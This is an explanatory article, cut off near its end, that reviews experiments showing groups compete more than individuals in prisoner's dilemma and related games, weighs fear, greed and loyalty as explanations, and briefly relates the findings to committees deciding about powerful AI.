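# Why groups compete more than individuals: the interindividual–intergroup discontinuity effect and rivalry over powerful AI

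## The prisoner's dilemma and the comparison between individuals and groups

In social psychology, the interindividual–intergroup discontinuity effect is the finding that two groups dealing with each other usually compete more, and cooperate less, than two individuals in the same situation. The "discontinuity" is the gap between how individuals treat each other ("interindividual") and how groups treat each other ("intergroup"). Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1980s, mostly by having university students play a simple game for small sums of money. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals.

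Cabinets, boards and committees make many of the decisions that states and companies take about each other, now including some about powerful AI systems. If groups treat each other worse than individuals do, putting a committee in charge could make dealings with a rival harder, even if it has benefits within the state or company.

### From the group mind to a measurable difference

The suspicion that people behave worse together than apart is much older than the experiments. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, find a related idea in Plato's *Republic*, where Polemarchus defends the maxim that justice does good to friends and evil to enemies. Modern social science accounts usually begin with Gustave Le Bon's *The Crowd*, published in French in 1895. Le Bon thought that people in a crowd come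 to share a primitive and irrational collective mind. He considered crowds too impulsive to be moral in the sense of respecting conventions and restraining selfish impulses, but he acknowledged that they sometimes show great devotion and self-sacrifice.

William McDougall developed that concession further in *The Group Mind* (1920). He wrote that a man's selfish and altruistic tendencies are in perpetual conflict until group spirit lets them work together. This is close to one modern explanation of the effect, since a member who takes something from outsiders on behalf of his group can be selfish and generous at once.

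Then Floyd Allport attacked the idea of a group mind in his *Social Psychology* (1924). He argued that a crowd has no nervous system of its own and that only its members think and feel. In response, psychologists largely dropped the group mind, and Le Bon's and McDougall's ideas with it. The worry about groups survived outside psychology. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr wrote in 1941 that the group is "more arrogant, hypocritical, self-centered and more ruthless" than the individual, and that responsible statesmen feel the conflict between individual and group morality most sharply. In 1962 Allport himself conceded that even if psychologists got rid of the crowd mind, they would still have to describe how behaviour in crowds differs.

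Chester Insko, John Schopler, John Thibaut and their colleagues at the University of North Carolina studied roughly that problem without assuming a group mind. They gave individuals and groups the same choice and counted how often each took the competitive option. In one of the early experiments, McCallum, Harring and colleagues (1985), in *Competition and cooperation between groups and between individuals*, had either two people or two pairs of people play ten rounds for money, and the pairs competed more. The term "discontinuity" came from Thibaut. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, explain that he meant the contrast between the common hostility between groups and the friendly dispositions of their members. By 1991, the programme had observed the effect in six separate studies, most of them using the same standard format (Schopler,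 Insko and colleagues, 1991).

### The game

That format is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side earns more by competing, whatever the other side does, but both earn less if both compete than if both cooperate. (Many authors write "defect" instead of "compete".) The table shows the payoffs that Wildschut and Insko used, in credits that participants could exchange for a reward.

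| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| **A competes** | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

If B cooperates, A earns 60 by cooperating and 80 by competing. If B competes, A earns 20 by cooperating and 40 by competing. Competing earns A 20 more in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. If both compete, they earn 40 each, when they could have earned 60 each by cooperating.

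In this table, A has two reasons to compete. One is greed, since A gains 80 − 60 = 20 by competing if B cooperates. The other is fear of being exploited, since A saves 40 − 20 = 20 by competing if B competes too. The two amounts are equal in this table because competing adds 20 to a side's payoff whatever the other side does. Each side starts with 20, gets 20 more if it competes, and gets another 40 if the other side cooperates. Cooperating therefore means giving up 20 so that the other side gets 40.

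In a single round, therefore, trust makes no difference to a player who cares only about earnings. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, A can expect 20 + 40*p* from cooperating and 40 + 40*p* from competing. Competing earns 20 more for every value of *p*, so such a player competes. Fear can only change the choice of someone who would give up that 20 for a fair or jointly better result, provided the other side did the same.

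Repeating the game changes this, because even a selfish player has reason to cooperate if doing so now will bring cooperation later. Over ten rounds, each side gets 600 if both always cooperate, but only 400 if both always compete. For the game to work this way, the two sides must not be able to do better by taking turns exploiting each other. This requires the average of the two unequal payoffs to be lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation, as Takemura and Yuki state in *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?* In the table above, that average is (80 + 20) ÷ 2 = 50, which is below 60.

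A player might also want to earn more than the other side and care little about the amount. This player competes too, because competing turns a tie into a lead of 60 against a cooperator and a deficit of 60 into a tie against a competitor. A competitive choice could therefore come from fear, a wish for more money or a wish to come out ahead, and an experimenter cannot tell which from the choice alone.

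McCallum and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment by changing the payoffs so that competing reduced the opponent's earnings but left the player's own unchanged. Players could not earn more by competing, so the remaining reason to compete was how their earnings compared with the other side's. Groups still competed more than individuals, and McCallum and colleagues attributed much of the difference to a stronger wish among groups to win, or to avoid losing, regardless of what they earned.

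The other remedy is to ask participants about their reasons. Wildschut and Insko gave them a questionnaire after they had chosen but before they learned the other side's choice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had wanted to earn as much as possible, to earn more than the other side, to maximise joint earnings or to keep earnings equal, and how much they had distrusted the other side. Psychologists call the wish to earn more than the other side "MaxRel", short for maximising relative outcomes, though "concern with winning" is a plainer name. Such ratings are useful but weak evidence about causes, because people give them after deciding and may be justifying their choice as much as reporting their motives.

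### The laboratory procedure

Takemura and Yuki describe the standard procedure in unusual detail. They took it from a 1990 study by Insko and his colleagues. Students arrive one at a time, are given numbers to use instead of names, and draw slips of paper that assign them to rooms. In the group condition, two groups of three students sit in separate rooms and can't see into each other's room. In the individual condition, there are two players, each in a separate room. The experimenter explains the game, gives a quiz to check that everyone understands it, and takes them through a practice round.

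Each real round then runs as follows:

1. The players turn over a sheet that shows the payoff table and have 20 seconds to think about it. Members of a group may talk among themselves.
2. The two sides meet at a conversation table outside the rooms. Individuals go in person, while each group sends one representative, whom it picks itself and may replace at any time. They have 15 seconds to talk, must stay for all of it, and are not bound by anything they say.
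3. Everyone returns to the home rooms and has 20 seconds to write down a decision. A group has to reach a consensus on one choice.
4. The experimenter collects the decisions, works out the earnings, tells both sides the result and hands out a new table.

The amounts vary from round to round, but the four payoffs are always in the ratio 4:3:2:1, as with 80, 60, 40 and 20. In some versions of the procedure, the whole group goes to the meeting instead of a representative.

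Several details of the procedure guard against easy objections. The game stops after ten rounds, but the students are told there will be more, because players who know they are in the last round have no future cooperation to protect. The experimenter says "Group A" and "Group B", never "teams", and avoids the words "competition" and "cooperation". Researchers then calculate the competition rate, the share of choices that were competitive. People in the same session influence each other, so each session counts as one observation, and studies need many participants. Takemura and Yuki's 160 students yielded 44 observations, 26 from pairs of individuals and 18 from pairs of groups.

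The standard procedure realistically represents how groups deal with each other, but its realism makes it hard to tell why they compete. The group condition adds private discussion, a consensus rule, a go-between whose promises two other people can overturn, and an opponent that is itself a group, and any of these might increase competition. Later experimenters have therefore used groups with fewer of these features. Wildschut and colleagues seated three students in cubicles on each side of a laboratory and let each of them talk over a video link with the person opposite. Each student then decided alone, though members of a group expected to share their earnings. Wildschut and Insko removed discussion entirely. They told participants that they belonged to a group of about ten and that a majority vote would settle its choice, then had everyone choose once, in private. The experimenter never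 counted the votes, so the choices of the 398 participants could be treated as independent observations.

That design used a majority vote because a rule that binds members to one joint choice helps strangers feel like a group. Psychologists call such a rule, whether it requires a majority or consensus, procedural interdependence.

Economists have run the comparison differently from psychologists. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther put each three-person group at one computer and let it decide unanimously or by two votes to one. Of the 36 groups that reported how they had decided, 32 had been unanimous. Players knew whether they faced an individual or a group, but never learned who their opponents were. They played ten rounds against one opponent (a "supergame") before moving on to another, and made between 50 and 120 decisions in all. This design gives players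 far more chance to learn than the psychologists' ten rounds do, but it removes the meeting where opponents talk.

All these designs have to account for groups splitting their pay. If a group of three played for the same amounts as a single person, each member would be playing for a third of the money, and a difference in behaviour might reflect only the lower stakes. Takemura and Yuki divided the group payoffs by three to get the payoffs for individuals, so mutual cooperation earned a group 180, or 60 per member, and earned a lone player 60. Gong and colleagues showed groups and individuals the same numbers but made each unit of the experimental currency worth 6 cents to a group and 2 cents to an individual. Wildschut and Insko told group members that the table showed what each of them would earn.

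Even when pay per person is equal, individuals and groups differ in a way that no payment scheme can remove. With the payoffs in the table above, a lone player who exploits a cooperative opponent gains 20 and costs one stranger 40. A member of a three-person group who persuades the others to do the same gains 20, brings each of two companions 20, and costs three strangers 40 each. The proportions are the same, but the group member's choice can also be an act of generosity toward the companions.

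### The rival explanations

The comparison changes two things at once, who is choosing and whom they face, and an explanation can start from either.

People facing a group compete out of fear, because they expect it to be less trustworthy than a person and do not want to be exploited. Greed comes from the player's own group, whose members want to earn more or to come out ahead. Being in a group can make it easier to act on that wish in several ways, together called shielded self-interest. Fellow members may support a proposal to compete that a lone player would be embarrassed to act on. Members are also anonymous, since outsiders cannot tell which of them is responsible. Finally, a member can excuse a selfish choice as a favour to the others.

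A less selfish explanation is that members act out of loyalty. They feel bound by an ingroup-favouring norm, the expectation that they will put their group's interest before fairness to outsiders. A further explanation is that discussion helps a group work out that competing brings a higher payoff in any single round, and that cooperating may bring a higher total payoff if there are enough rounds.

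These explanations can all be partly true, and Wildschut and colleagues describe the effect as having several causes. But the explanations predict different results in some cases. For example, members who must answer to their own group for their choices should compete more if loyalty drives competition, but less if anonymity drives it, because their choices are visible.

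## How large and how general the difference is

The 2003 review by Wildschut and colleagues drew its 130 comparisons from 48 experiments. Its average covers many different situations, so competition rates from similar experiments give a better idea of the size of the difference. Takemura and Yuki collected these rates for twelve comparisons in seven American papers. On average, individuals competed in about 15% of rounds and groups in about 51%. Groups competed more in all twelve comparisons, by 19 to 47 percentage points.

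Rates of competition vary widely between experiments, from 4% to 29% of rounds for individuals and from 28% to 75% for groups. Men playing alone in McCallum and colleagues' first experiment competed in 29% of rounds, slightly more than the groups in two later experiments, at 28%. The setting can evidently matter as much as whether the player is a group, so comparisons between groups and individuals are safe only within the same experiment. The players' sex does not explain the variation in any simple way. The gap between groups and individuals was wider among women in McCallum and colleagues' first experiment (47 percentage points, against 37 among men), but wider among men in their second (38 against 20).

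A gap in percentage points also doesn't show how much sessions of the same kind vary. Most papers on the effect don't report this variation, but Takemura and Yuki do for their experiment in Japan. Individuals there competed in 26% of rounds and groups in 50%, with a standard deviation of 26 or 27 points in each condition. The gap of 24 points is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair of groups would compete more than a randomly chosen pair of individuals about three times in four, and the individuals would compete more the rest of the time. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 44 sessions, and a true gap anywhere from about 8 to 40 points would fit the data.

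### What widens and narrows the gap

Wildschut and colleagues found that four features of an experiment were each associated with the size of the effect after accounting for the other three.

The size of the gap between groups and individuals depended partly on how the opponent behaved. Some experimenters let both sides play freely, while others control the opponent's choices. The gap was larger when the opponent played freely or always cooperated, and smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition. That makes sense if groups are readier than individuals to exploit an opponent who doesn't retaliate, since exploiting one who reciprocates is less rewarding.

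In an Amsterdam experiment, reported in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017) seated 294 students alone at computers. Some played for themselves. The others believed that a lottery had made them the representative of a university team, whose members would all share in the result. In each round a player received ten coins, each worth twice as much to the other player as to its owner, and decided how many to give away. The other player was really a computer program that gave six coins in the first round and then gave whatever the student had given in the previous round. In the first round, before the students could notice this, representatives gave about 4.8 coins and individuals about 5.7, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Over the next 34 rounds the two kinds of player gave almost the same amount, 6.15 and 6.13 coins.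 A gap remained only among students who knew that the computer might sometimes alter a gift without telling the recipient, with representatives giving 4.96 coins and individuals 5.81.

The gap was also larger when members of a group made one joint decision instead of separate ones, when participants could talk freely, and when the payoffs put the two sides' interests in sharp conflict. Talking can widen the gap by increasing cooperation more between individuals than between groups.

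Wildschut and colleagues looked at these four features because each should matter if groups feel more fear and more greed than individuals do. All four results matched the theory's predictions, but they support it less strongly than four experiments would, because the review compared studies that other researchers had designed for their own purposes. Experiments that let people talk may differ in other ways from experiments that don't, and statistical adjustment can remove only recorded differences. The results also don't show how much fear and greed each contribute to the effect.

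### Other countries, other tasks and more players

Takemura and Yuki chose Japan because an old view in cross-cultural psychology predicted a bigger effect there. On that view, East Asians are "collectivists" who favour their own group, distrust outsiders and value harmony between individuals. If so, Japanese groups would compete more than American groups, and Japanese individuals would compete less than American individuals.

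In Takemura and Yuki's Japanese experiment, groups competed in 50% of rounds, compared with 51% in the 1990 American experiment whose procedure it copied. Japanese individuals competed in 26% of rounds, compared with 5% for the Americans, so the gap between groups and individuals was about half as large in Japan. It appeared in all ten rounds and did not change significantly over them. Takemura and Yuki suggest that the Japanese individuals competed more because people in Japan trust strangers less, having less need to in a society of close and lasting ties. That may be right, but American individuals in McCallum and colleagues' experiments competed about as often as the Japanese individuals did. Takemura and Yuki also could not test the difference between the countries, because the American papers lacked the necessary figures. They mention an earlier comparison of the United States with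 the Netherlands, by Wildschut, Lodewijkx and Insko, which found no difference. Groups competed more than individuals in all three countries, but it remains unclear whether the size of the gap depends on culture.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Pemberton, Insko and Schopler published studies in 1996 in which people kept diaries of their daily dealings. According to Takemura and Yuki's summary, people met with competition more often in dealings between groups than in dealings between individuals. This evidence is useful because experimenters hadn't set the payoffs. But Hoyle, Pinkley and Insko found in 1989 that people generally believe groups to be more competitive, and a diarist who believes this may judge the same behaviour more harshly when it comes from a group. People also choose many of the individuals they deal with, but often meet other groups because the two groups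 are rivals, as sports teams are. The diaries therefore show that the pattern is familiar in ordinary life, but can't show that being in a group causes it.

Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001), in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, tried to produce the effect in the laboratory without a table of payoffs. In the version that Wildschut and colleagues describe, players folded paper into origami products and exchanged them under rules that created the same incentives as a prisoner's dilemma, and groups again competed more than individuals. This answers the objection that the effect arises because three people interpret an abstract grid of numbers differently from one person.

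Wildschut and Insko also cite bargaining studies, two of the ultimatum game and one of the dictator game, in which groups claimed a larger share for themselves than individuals did. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to split a sum of money, and both sides get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In the dictator game, the other side has to accept the split. The dictator game is especially informative because the side dividing the money can't lose anything to its opponent and so has no reason to fear it.

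The standard experiment has only two sides, but many rivalries have more. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1994), in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, compared three individuals playing each other with three groups playing each other, and found as large a difference in competitiveness as with two sides. They also found that groups competed more than individuals in two other games designed for more players.

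The evidence for the effect is less secure when one side has more power. Wildschut and Insko gave some of their 398 participants the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and others a version in which one side had more control over its own earnings or over the other side's. Across all the games, 74% of those who believed they were in a group competed, against 63% of those who played as individuals. The gap was 26 points in the ordinary game (69% against 43%), but it averaged only about 7 points in the four unequal positions and was 3 points or less in three of them. Wildschut and Insko treat the effect as general because this difference between equal and unequal games was not statistically significant, though they acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. With about 40 people in each of the ten conditions, the result is compatible with an effect that holds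 in every game and with one that shrinks considerably when power is unequal.

Whether a smaller committee would be safer depends partly on how group size affects cooperation. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, McGlynn and Harding (2009) had 487 students play ten rounds in which an individual faced either another individual or a group of two to eight people. Before play began, individuals and groups distrusted each other. Two individuals cooperated more than an individual and a group did, but the size of the group made no difference, even when it was only a pair. McGlynn and Harding conclude that the change from one person to two is a true discontinuity rather than the first step of a gradual rise.

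The evidence for that first step is better than the evidence that adding more members has no further effect. If McGlynn and Harding spread their students evenly over the eight conditions, each condition had only about eleven sessions, too few to rule out moderate differences between, say, groups of three and groups of seven. A steady rise from two members to eight would have been easier to notice, and they did not find one. But their groups faced only individuals, so the experiment doesn't settle how size matters when two groups face each other.

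### What makes people act as a group

If two people are enough, the number of members can't be what matters most. Psychologists use the word "entitativity" for the degree to which a set of people forms, or appears to form, a single unit. Insko, Hoyle and colleagues (1988), in *Individual-group discontinuity*, tried to find out what produces it by building up a group one element at a time. Two sets of three students played ten rounds, under one of five arrangements:

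- **Shared earnings.** The three sat in separate rooms and each played against one person from the other side, but they shared what they earned.
- **Contact.** They sat in the same room but could not talk.
- **Discussion.** They had to discuss their choices with each other, and then each made a separate choice.
- **Consensus.** They had to agree on those separate choices.
- **Full group.** The three acted together against the other three.

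Cooperation was lower under consensus than under the first three arrangements, and it fell no further when the three students acted as a full group. The students behaved like a typical group once they had to agree, but not when they only sat together or talked the decision over. Insko and colleagues concluded that a consensus rule is necessary for a set of people to become a psychologically real group.

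Later work suggests that "necessary" is too strong. In Wildschut and Insko's ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the gap was 26 points with a majority rule and no discussion. The gap may depend on procedural interdependence, which either rule creates. The 2003 review's finding that the gap is larger when groups decide jointly also fits this reading.

*Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, a later paper with the same main title as the 1994 one, draws on the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1958 proposal that people see others as a group when those others share a common fate, are close together or resemble each other. In the first of its two experiments, sets of three students competed more when the members of each set shared a common fate than when they did not. There was no consistent evidence that closeness or similarity mattered.

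In the second experiment, the researchers varied these features for only one of the two sets and kept the three members of the other set in separate rooms. When the members of the first set shared a common fate, they competed more, and so did the three people facing them, even though the only thing that had changed for those three was what they saw of the first set. A statistical analysis of the ratings suggested that feeling more like a unit made people greedier, that seeing the other side as more of a unit made people more afraid of it, and that both greed and fear led to competition. The analysis depends on correlations between measured feelings, so these explanations are less certain than the rise in competition itself.

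This seems to conflict with the 1988 experiment, where sharing earnings was not enough. But every arrangement Insko and colleagues compared involved some common stake, so they could not see what happens without one. A common stake may raise competition somewhat, and a binding joint decision may raise it further.

The economists Cooper and Kagel came to a similar view by a different method. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games* (2022), some participants played alone and others played in teams of two that decided together. In a third condition, one member of a fixed pair made every decision and the other stayed silent. These deciders behaved much like people who played alone. Cooper and Kagel infer that having a teammate changes little in itself, and that teams behave differently mainly because they talk and decide together. The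 results of Wildschut and colleagues' experiment with video links are partly consistent with this. Students who would share their earnings but decided separately and in private competed in 26% of cases, compared with 17% for individuals, and the difference was not significant. The gap was much larger when members expected to discuss their choices with each other afterwards, so an expected discussion, and not only a formal rule, can bind people to their group.

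These results suggest that how an institution makes decisions may affect how competitive it is. A president who has advisers but decides alone may be closer to the silent-partner condition than to a group, while a board that has to vote is closer to the groups that competed most. This is an extrapolation from experiments on students with small sums at stake.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were university students, and most were strangers to each other. The students in Wildschut and Insko's experiment were predominantly white British women, and 134 of the 160 in Takemura and Yuki's were men. Takemura and Yuki ask whether their result would hold between friends or acquaintances, or if members could get to know each other before they played. Standing groups differ from groups of three students who met a few minutes earlier, because their members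 have a history together and will meet the same rivals again.

The experiments are also small, and their samples are even smaller when each session counts as one observation. Wildschut and Insko note that only one of the 48 experiments in the 2003 review had more participants than their own study, which had 398.

Small experiments are a particular problem when journals prefer positive results. If sessions vary as much as they did in Japan, an experiment with 44 of them must find a gap of about 16 points to reach statistical significance. If the true gap were 10 points, most such experiments would miss it, and the few that detected it would overestimate it. The smallest of the twelve gaps in Takemura and Yuki's list of American comparisons is 19 points. Selective publication could explain the absence of smaller gaps, but so could a large effect. Nine of the gaps are 35 points or more, which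 is harder to explain that way, so selective publication has more likely exaggerated the effect than created it.

Preregistration would help to settle the matter. Researchers who preregister an experiment publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data, so that they can't adjust either to fit the results. Most of this research predates the practice. Wildschut and Insko published their experiment in 2025, but they completed it before preregistration became common in social psychology and did not preregister it. The overall gap in that experiment was only just significant, with a *p*-value of 0.042. If groups and individuals were really alike, a difference at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it carries more weight because many others point the same way.

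But many of those results come from the same people. Insko co-wrote all seven American papers in Takemura and Yuki's list, and he and Schopler co-wrote the 2003 review with Wildschut, its first author, and two others. Wildschut also worked on the Amsterdam experiment. Takemura and Yuki ran theirs independently in Sapporo, but Insko advised them on planning it and interpreting the results. None of this implies that anyone did anything wrong, and experiments from a long programme in one laboratory are easy to compare. But a quirk in their shared instructions or payoffs would affect all of them, and reviewing them together would not reveal it.

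Work from outside this network therefore deserves extra weight. McGlynn and Harding's sample of 487 students is one of the larger ones, and it showed a clear difference between one player and two. Meier and Hinsz (2004), cited by Takemura and Yuki, studied aggression instead of money and also found a discontinuity between groups and individuals. The most telling confirmation comes from economists, who pay participants by results and had no attachment to the psychologists' theory. Kagel and McGee (2016), in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, found that teams of two at first cooperated significantly less than individuals, as the psychologists would have expected, but soon cooperated more. The psychologists' experiments usually lasted ten rounds and were unlikely to reveal such a reversal.

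## The view that groups compete out of fear

Kagel and McGee's teams competed more than individuals only at first, when they had little experience with the game or their opponents. Fear could explain this, because people have the most reason to protect themselves when they don't know what to expect.

Reinders Folmer and colleagues set out the argument that people learn to think of groups as more aggressive, deceitful and competitive than individuals. They therefore expect a group to compete, and they compete first to protect their own side. Psychologists call this schema-based distrust, a schema being a general picture of a kind of thing that people apply to each new example. On this view, two groups can compete even if neither is greedy. Each would settle for mutual cooperation but doubts that the other will cooperate. Each then sees the other compete and concludes that it was right to be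 suspicious.

Trust and cooperation are closely related. Cohen and Insko (2008), in *War and Peace*, define trust as the expectation that the opponent will cooperate, whether out of goodwill or for some other reason. They describe a 2001 experiment in which groups of three estimated how likely the other group was to cooperate. Groups that expected to play a single round put the chance at 47% and cooperated 44% of the time. Groups that expected several rounds put it at 70% and cooperated 72% of the time. Among groups that expected several rounds and whose members tended to think abstractly, those with high trust cooperated 93% of the time, compared with 10% for those with low trust.

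The contrast between 93% and 10% is very large, but the experimenters measured trust rather than assigning it. People who already mean to compete may assume that the other side will too. The groups' distrust also seems to have reflected little prejudice, since their expectations matched how groups behaved. Groups expecting a single round correctly thought the other side was slightly more likely than not to compete.

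The Amsterdam experiment by Reinders Folmer and colleagues gives better evidence of prejudice, because every student faced the same reciprocating program. Even in the games without altered gifts, where representatives and individuals received almost the same amounts, representatives thought the other player was more intent on maximising their own earnings. Their average rating was 4.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.81 among individuals. Representatives also rated the other player as slightly less kind and generous overall. Some of this may reflect the role rather than distrust, since a team's representative is supposed to earn money for the team.

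Insko and Schopler's 1994 paper on games with three sides, *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, also reports that talk between groups contained more statements of fear than talk between individuals. But talk between groups contained more statements of greed too, so this finding can't show which of the two made the groups compete.

### Separating fear from greed

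In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a frightened player and a greedy one both defect. Experimenters can tell them apart by adding a safe third choice. Insko's laboratory has used a version called PDG-Alt, in which a side can withdraw and receive an intermediate amount whatever the other side does.

Suppose A and B play the game with payoffs of 80, 60, 40 and 20, but either can withdraw for a guaranteed 50. If A is certain that B will compete, A gets 20 by cooperating, 40 by competing and 50 by withdrawing, so A should withdraw if motivated by fear. If A is certain that B will cooperate, A gets 60 by cooperating, 80 by competing and 50 by withdrawing, so A should compete if motivated by greed. Competing is no longer the best protection, so it is a better sign of greed than in the ordinary game.

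The third choice also makes trust matter to a player who cares only about earnings. If B never withdraws and cooperates with probability *p*, A can expect 40 + 40*p* from competing, which is more than the 50 from withdrawing only if *p* is above one quarter. Such a player therefore competes only if he trusts the other side enough to think that exploiting it will pay, whereas in a single round of the ordinary game he competes regardless.

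Reinders Folmer and colleagues used accidents to separate greed from distrust. In half of their games, the computer removed three coins from a gift in every fourth round, alternating between the student's gifts and the program's. A student whose own gift had shrunk knew about it and could make up for it in the next round, at some cost, so failing to do so would suggest greed. A student who received a shrunken gift could not tell whether the other player had meant it, so giving less in return would suggest distrust.

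After the other player's accidents, representatives gave an average of 4.29 coins and individuals 5.39. In the same rounds of games without accidents, representatives gave 6.15 and individuals 6.07. The accidents therefore reduced giving more between representatives than between individuals, and this difference was statistically significant. After their own accidents, representatives gave 4.98 coins and individuals 5.82, but the same comparison was not significant. Reinders Folmer and colleagues conclude that fear is the likelier cause. However, the gaps of 1.10 and 0.84 coins are similar, and finding one effect significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ, so the experiment is decent evidence for fear but only weak evidence against greed.

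### Acting as a group and facing one

Changing only one side from an individual to a group should be more informative than changing both at once. If people fear groups, they should compete more against a group, even when they are playing alone. If belonging to a group makes people greedy, groups should compete more than individuals, even against a single person.

*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) reports an experiment of this kind. Sets of three people played the prisoner's dilemma against what they believed was another set of three. The experimenters varied only which sets had to make one choice by majority vote. The rule applied to both sets (group-on-group), only the participants' own set (group-on-one), only the opposing set (one-on-group) or neither (one-on-one).

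Participants competed less in one-on-one play than in the other three conditions combined. They competed more in group-on-group play than in the two mixed conditions combined, and the mixed conditions did not differ significantly from each other. Facing a group seemed to increase competition about as much as acting as part of a group.

The result suggests, but does not quite prove, that a lone decision-maker competes more against a group than against another individual. The experimenters compared one-on-one play with the other three conditions combined, so a high rate of competition between groups could alone have produced the difference. But the result fits what McGlynn and Harding found when individuals faced groups, and it fits the common-fate experiment in the later paper *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*. If this carries over to institutions, replacing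 one of two rival committees with a single leader would make their dealings less competitive, but still more competitive than dealings between two single leaders.

Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, also tested both playing against a group and being in a group. Each increased competition, with stronger evidence for being in a group. In their analysis, distrust helped to explain both effects. This complicates the idea that facing a group produces fear and belonging to one produces greed, because being in a group may itself make people more suspicious, whoever the opponent is. The fear explanation could then be right even if people have no special fear of groups.

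### The pre-emptive strike experiment

A game in which nobody can gain by exploiting the other side tests this view more directly. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) starts from Thomas Hobbes, who named "diffidence", or distrust, as one of three principal causes of quarrel. In its game, each player starts with 500 yen and can press a button to attack. If nobody attacks, everyone keeps the full amount. An attack costs the attacker 100 yen and the victim 400. If both sides press the button, only the earlier attack counts.

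Peace pays 500 and a successful attack pays 400, so a player has no reason to attack out of greed. Attacking makes sense only as protection. If a player thinks the opponent will attack with probability *q*, and each is equally likely to be faster if both attack, the player can expect 500 − 400*q* from holding back and 400 − 150*q* from attacking. A player who cares about money should therefore attack only if *q* is above 0.4.

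Someone might still attack out of spite, giving up 100 yen to finish 300 yen ahead of the opponent. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi tested this in 2013 by having some participants play against opponents who could not attack. Only one of those 26 participants attacked, compared with nearly half of those whose opponents could.

Mifune and colleagues recruited 399 students in Japan and had individuals and groups of three face each other in all four combinations. Each group sat in a soundproof cubicle with one computer. The starting money and the losses were the same per person for groups and individuals. Players rehearsed every possible outcome and then had five minutes to decide what to do. Groups used the time to discuss it. After a five-second countdown, either side could attack within the next 30 seconds. Most attackers had evidently decided beforehand, because their average time was well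 under a second in every condition, apart from one individual who waited more than twelve seconds before attacking a group.

Since fear should be the only motive for attacking in this game, Mifune and colleagues predicted that both individuals and groups would attack more often against a group. The table gives the numbers of attacks implied by their statistical tests.

| Who decided | Opponent | Attacked |
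|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Individual | Group | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Group | Individual | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Group | Group | 22 of 50 (44%) |

The prediction failed. Groups attacked other groups about as often as individuals attacked other individuals. Individuals attacked groups slightly less often than they attacked each other, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Groups attacked lone individuals much more often than players attacked in any other condition, and this was the only clear difference.

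With 50 decisions in each condition, the experiment is too small to rule out a modest discontinuity effect. The true attack rate could be up to about 21 percentage points higher for groups facing groups than for individuals facing individuals. But these results are very hard to reconcile with a gap like the 36 points in the American prisoner's dilemma experiments.

The mixed pairings are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that people see groups as dangerous. Individuals who faced a group were in the most danger, since 72% of those groups attacked, yet they attacked least. Against groups attacking at that rate, and with equal speed, they could have expected 292 yen from attacking and only 212 from holding back. The groups faced individuals who attacked 34% of the time, too rarely for attacking to earn more than holding back.

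Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups felt threatened because an attack by one person would cost the three members 1,200 yen in total, while their own attack would cost that person only 400. Groups facing other groups also stood to lose 1,200 yen and attacked much less, so the imbalance, rather than the size of the loss, would have to be what frightened them. Another suggestion is that the groups expected a lone person to be afraid of them and therefore likely to attack. In either case the motive would still be fear, but a group's fear of an individual, which is the opposite of what schema-based distrust predicts. This fits better with Winquist and Larson's finding that being in a group can itself increase distrust, although groups facing other groups showed no sign of such an increase.

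Spite is harder to exclude than the rules suggest, because the 2013 check tested individuals, and groups may care more than individuals do about coming out ahead. But a general wish to win should also have made groups attack other groups more often, and it did not.

The game may also be poorly suited to showing the effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual competition is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The pre-emptive strike game has two equilibria, because a player who expects peace should keep the peace and one who expects an attack should attack. Mifune and colleagues cite experiments by Wolf and others in which groups competed more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma but not in three other games with two equilibria. They also note that five minutes of compulsory deliberation may have changed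 how fear affected decisions. Even so, the experiment counts against the simplest version of the fear explanation. Players faced a real threat, since about two in five or more attacked in most conditions, yet pairs of groups were no more aggressive than pairs of individuals.

### When trust invites exploitation

When a group trusts another group to cooperate, it has less reason to compete in self-defense, but competing also looks more profitable because it can exploit the other side's cooperation. Insko, Kirchner and colleagues (2005), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, call this the paradox of expected cooperation. Trust therefore may not stop groups from competing, as it should if fear were the whole explanation.

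They studied it in two experiments with the three-choice game, where it is easier to see. In the ordinary game, a player who stops competing has to cooperate, but in the three-choice game, a player who no longer feels the need to withdraw can either cooperate or compete.

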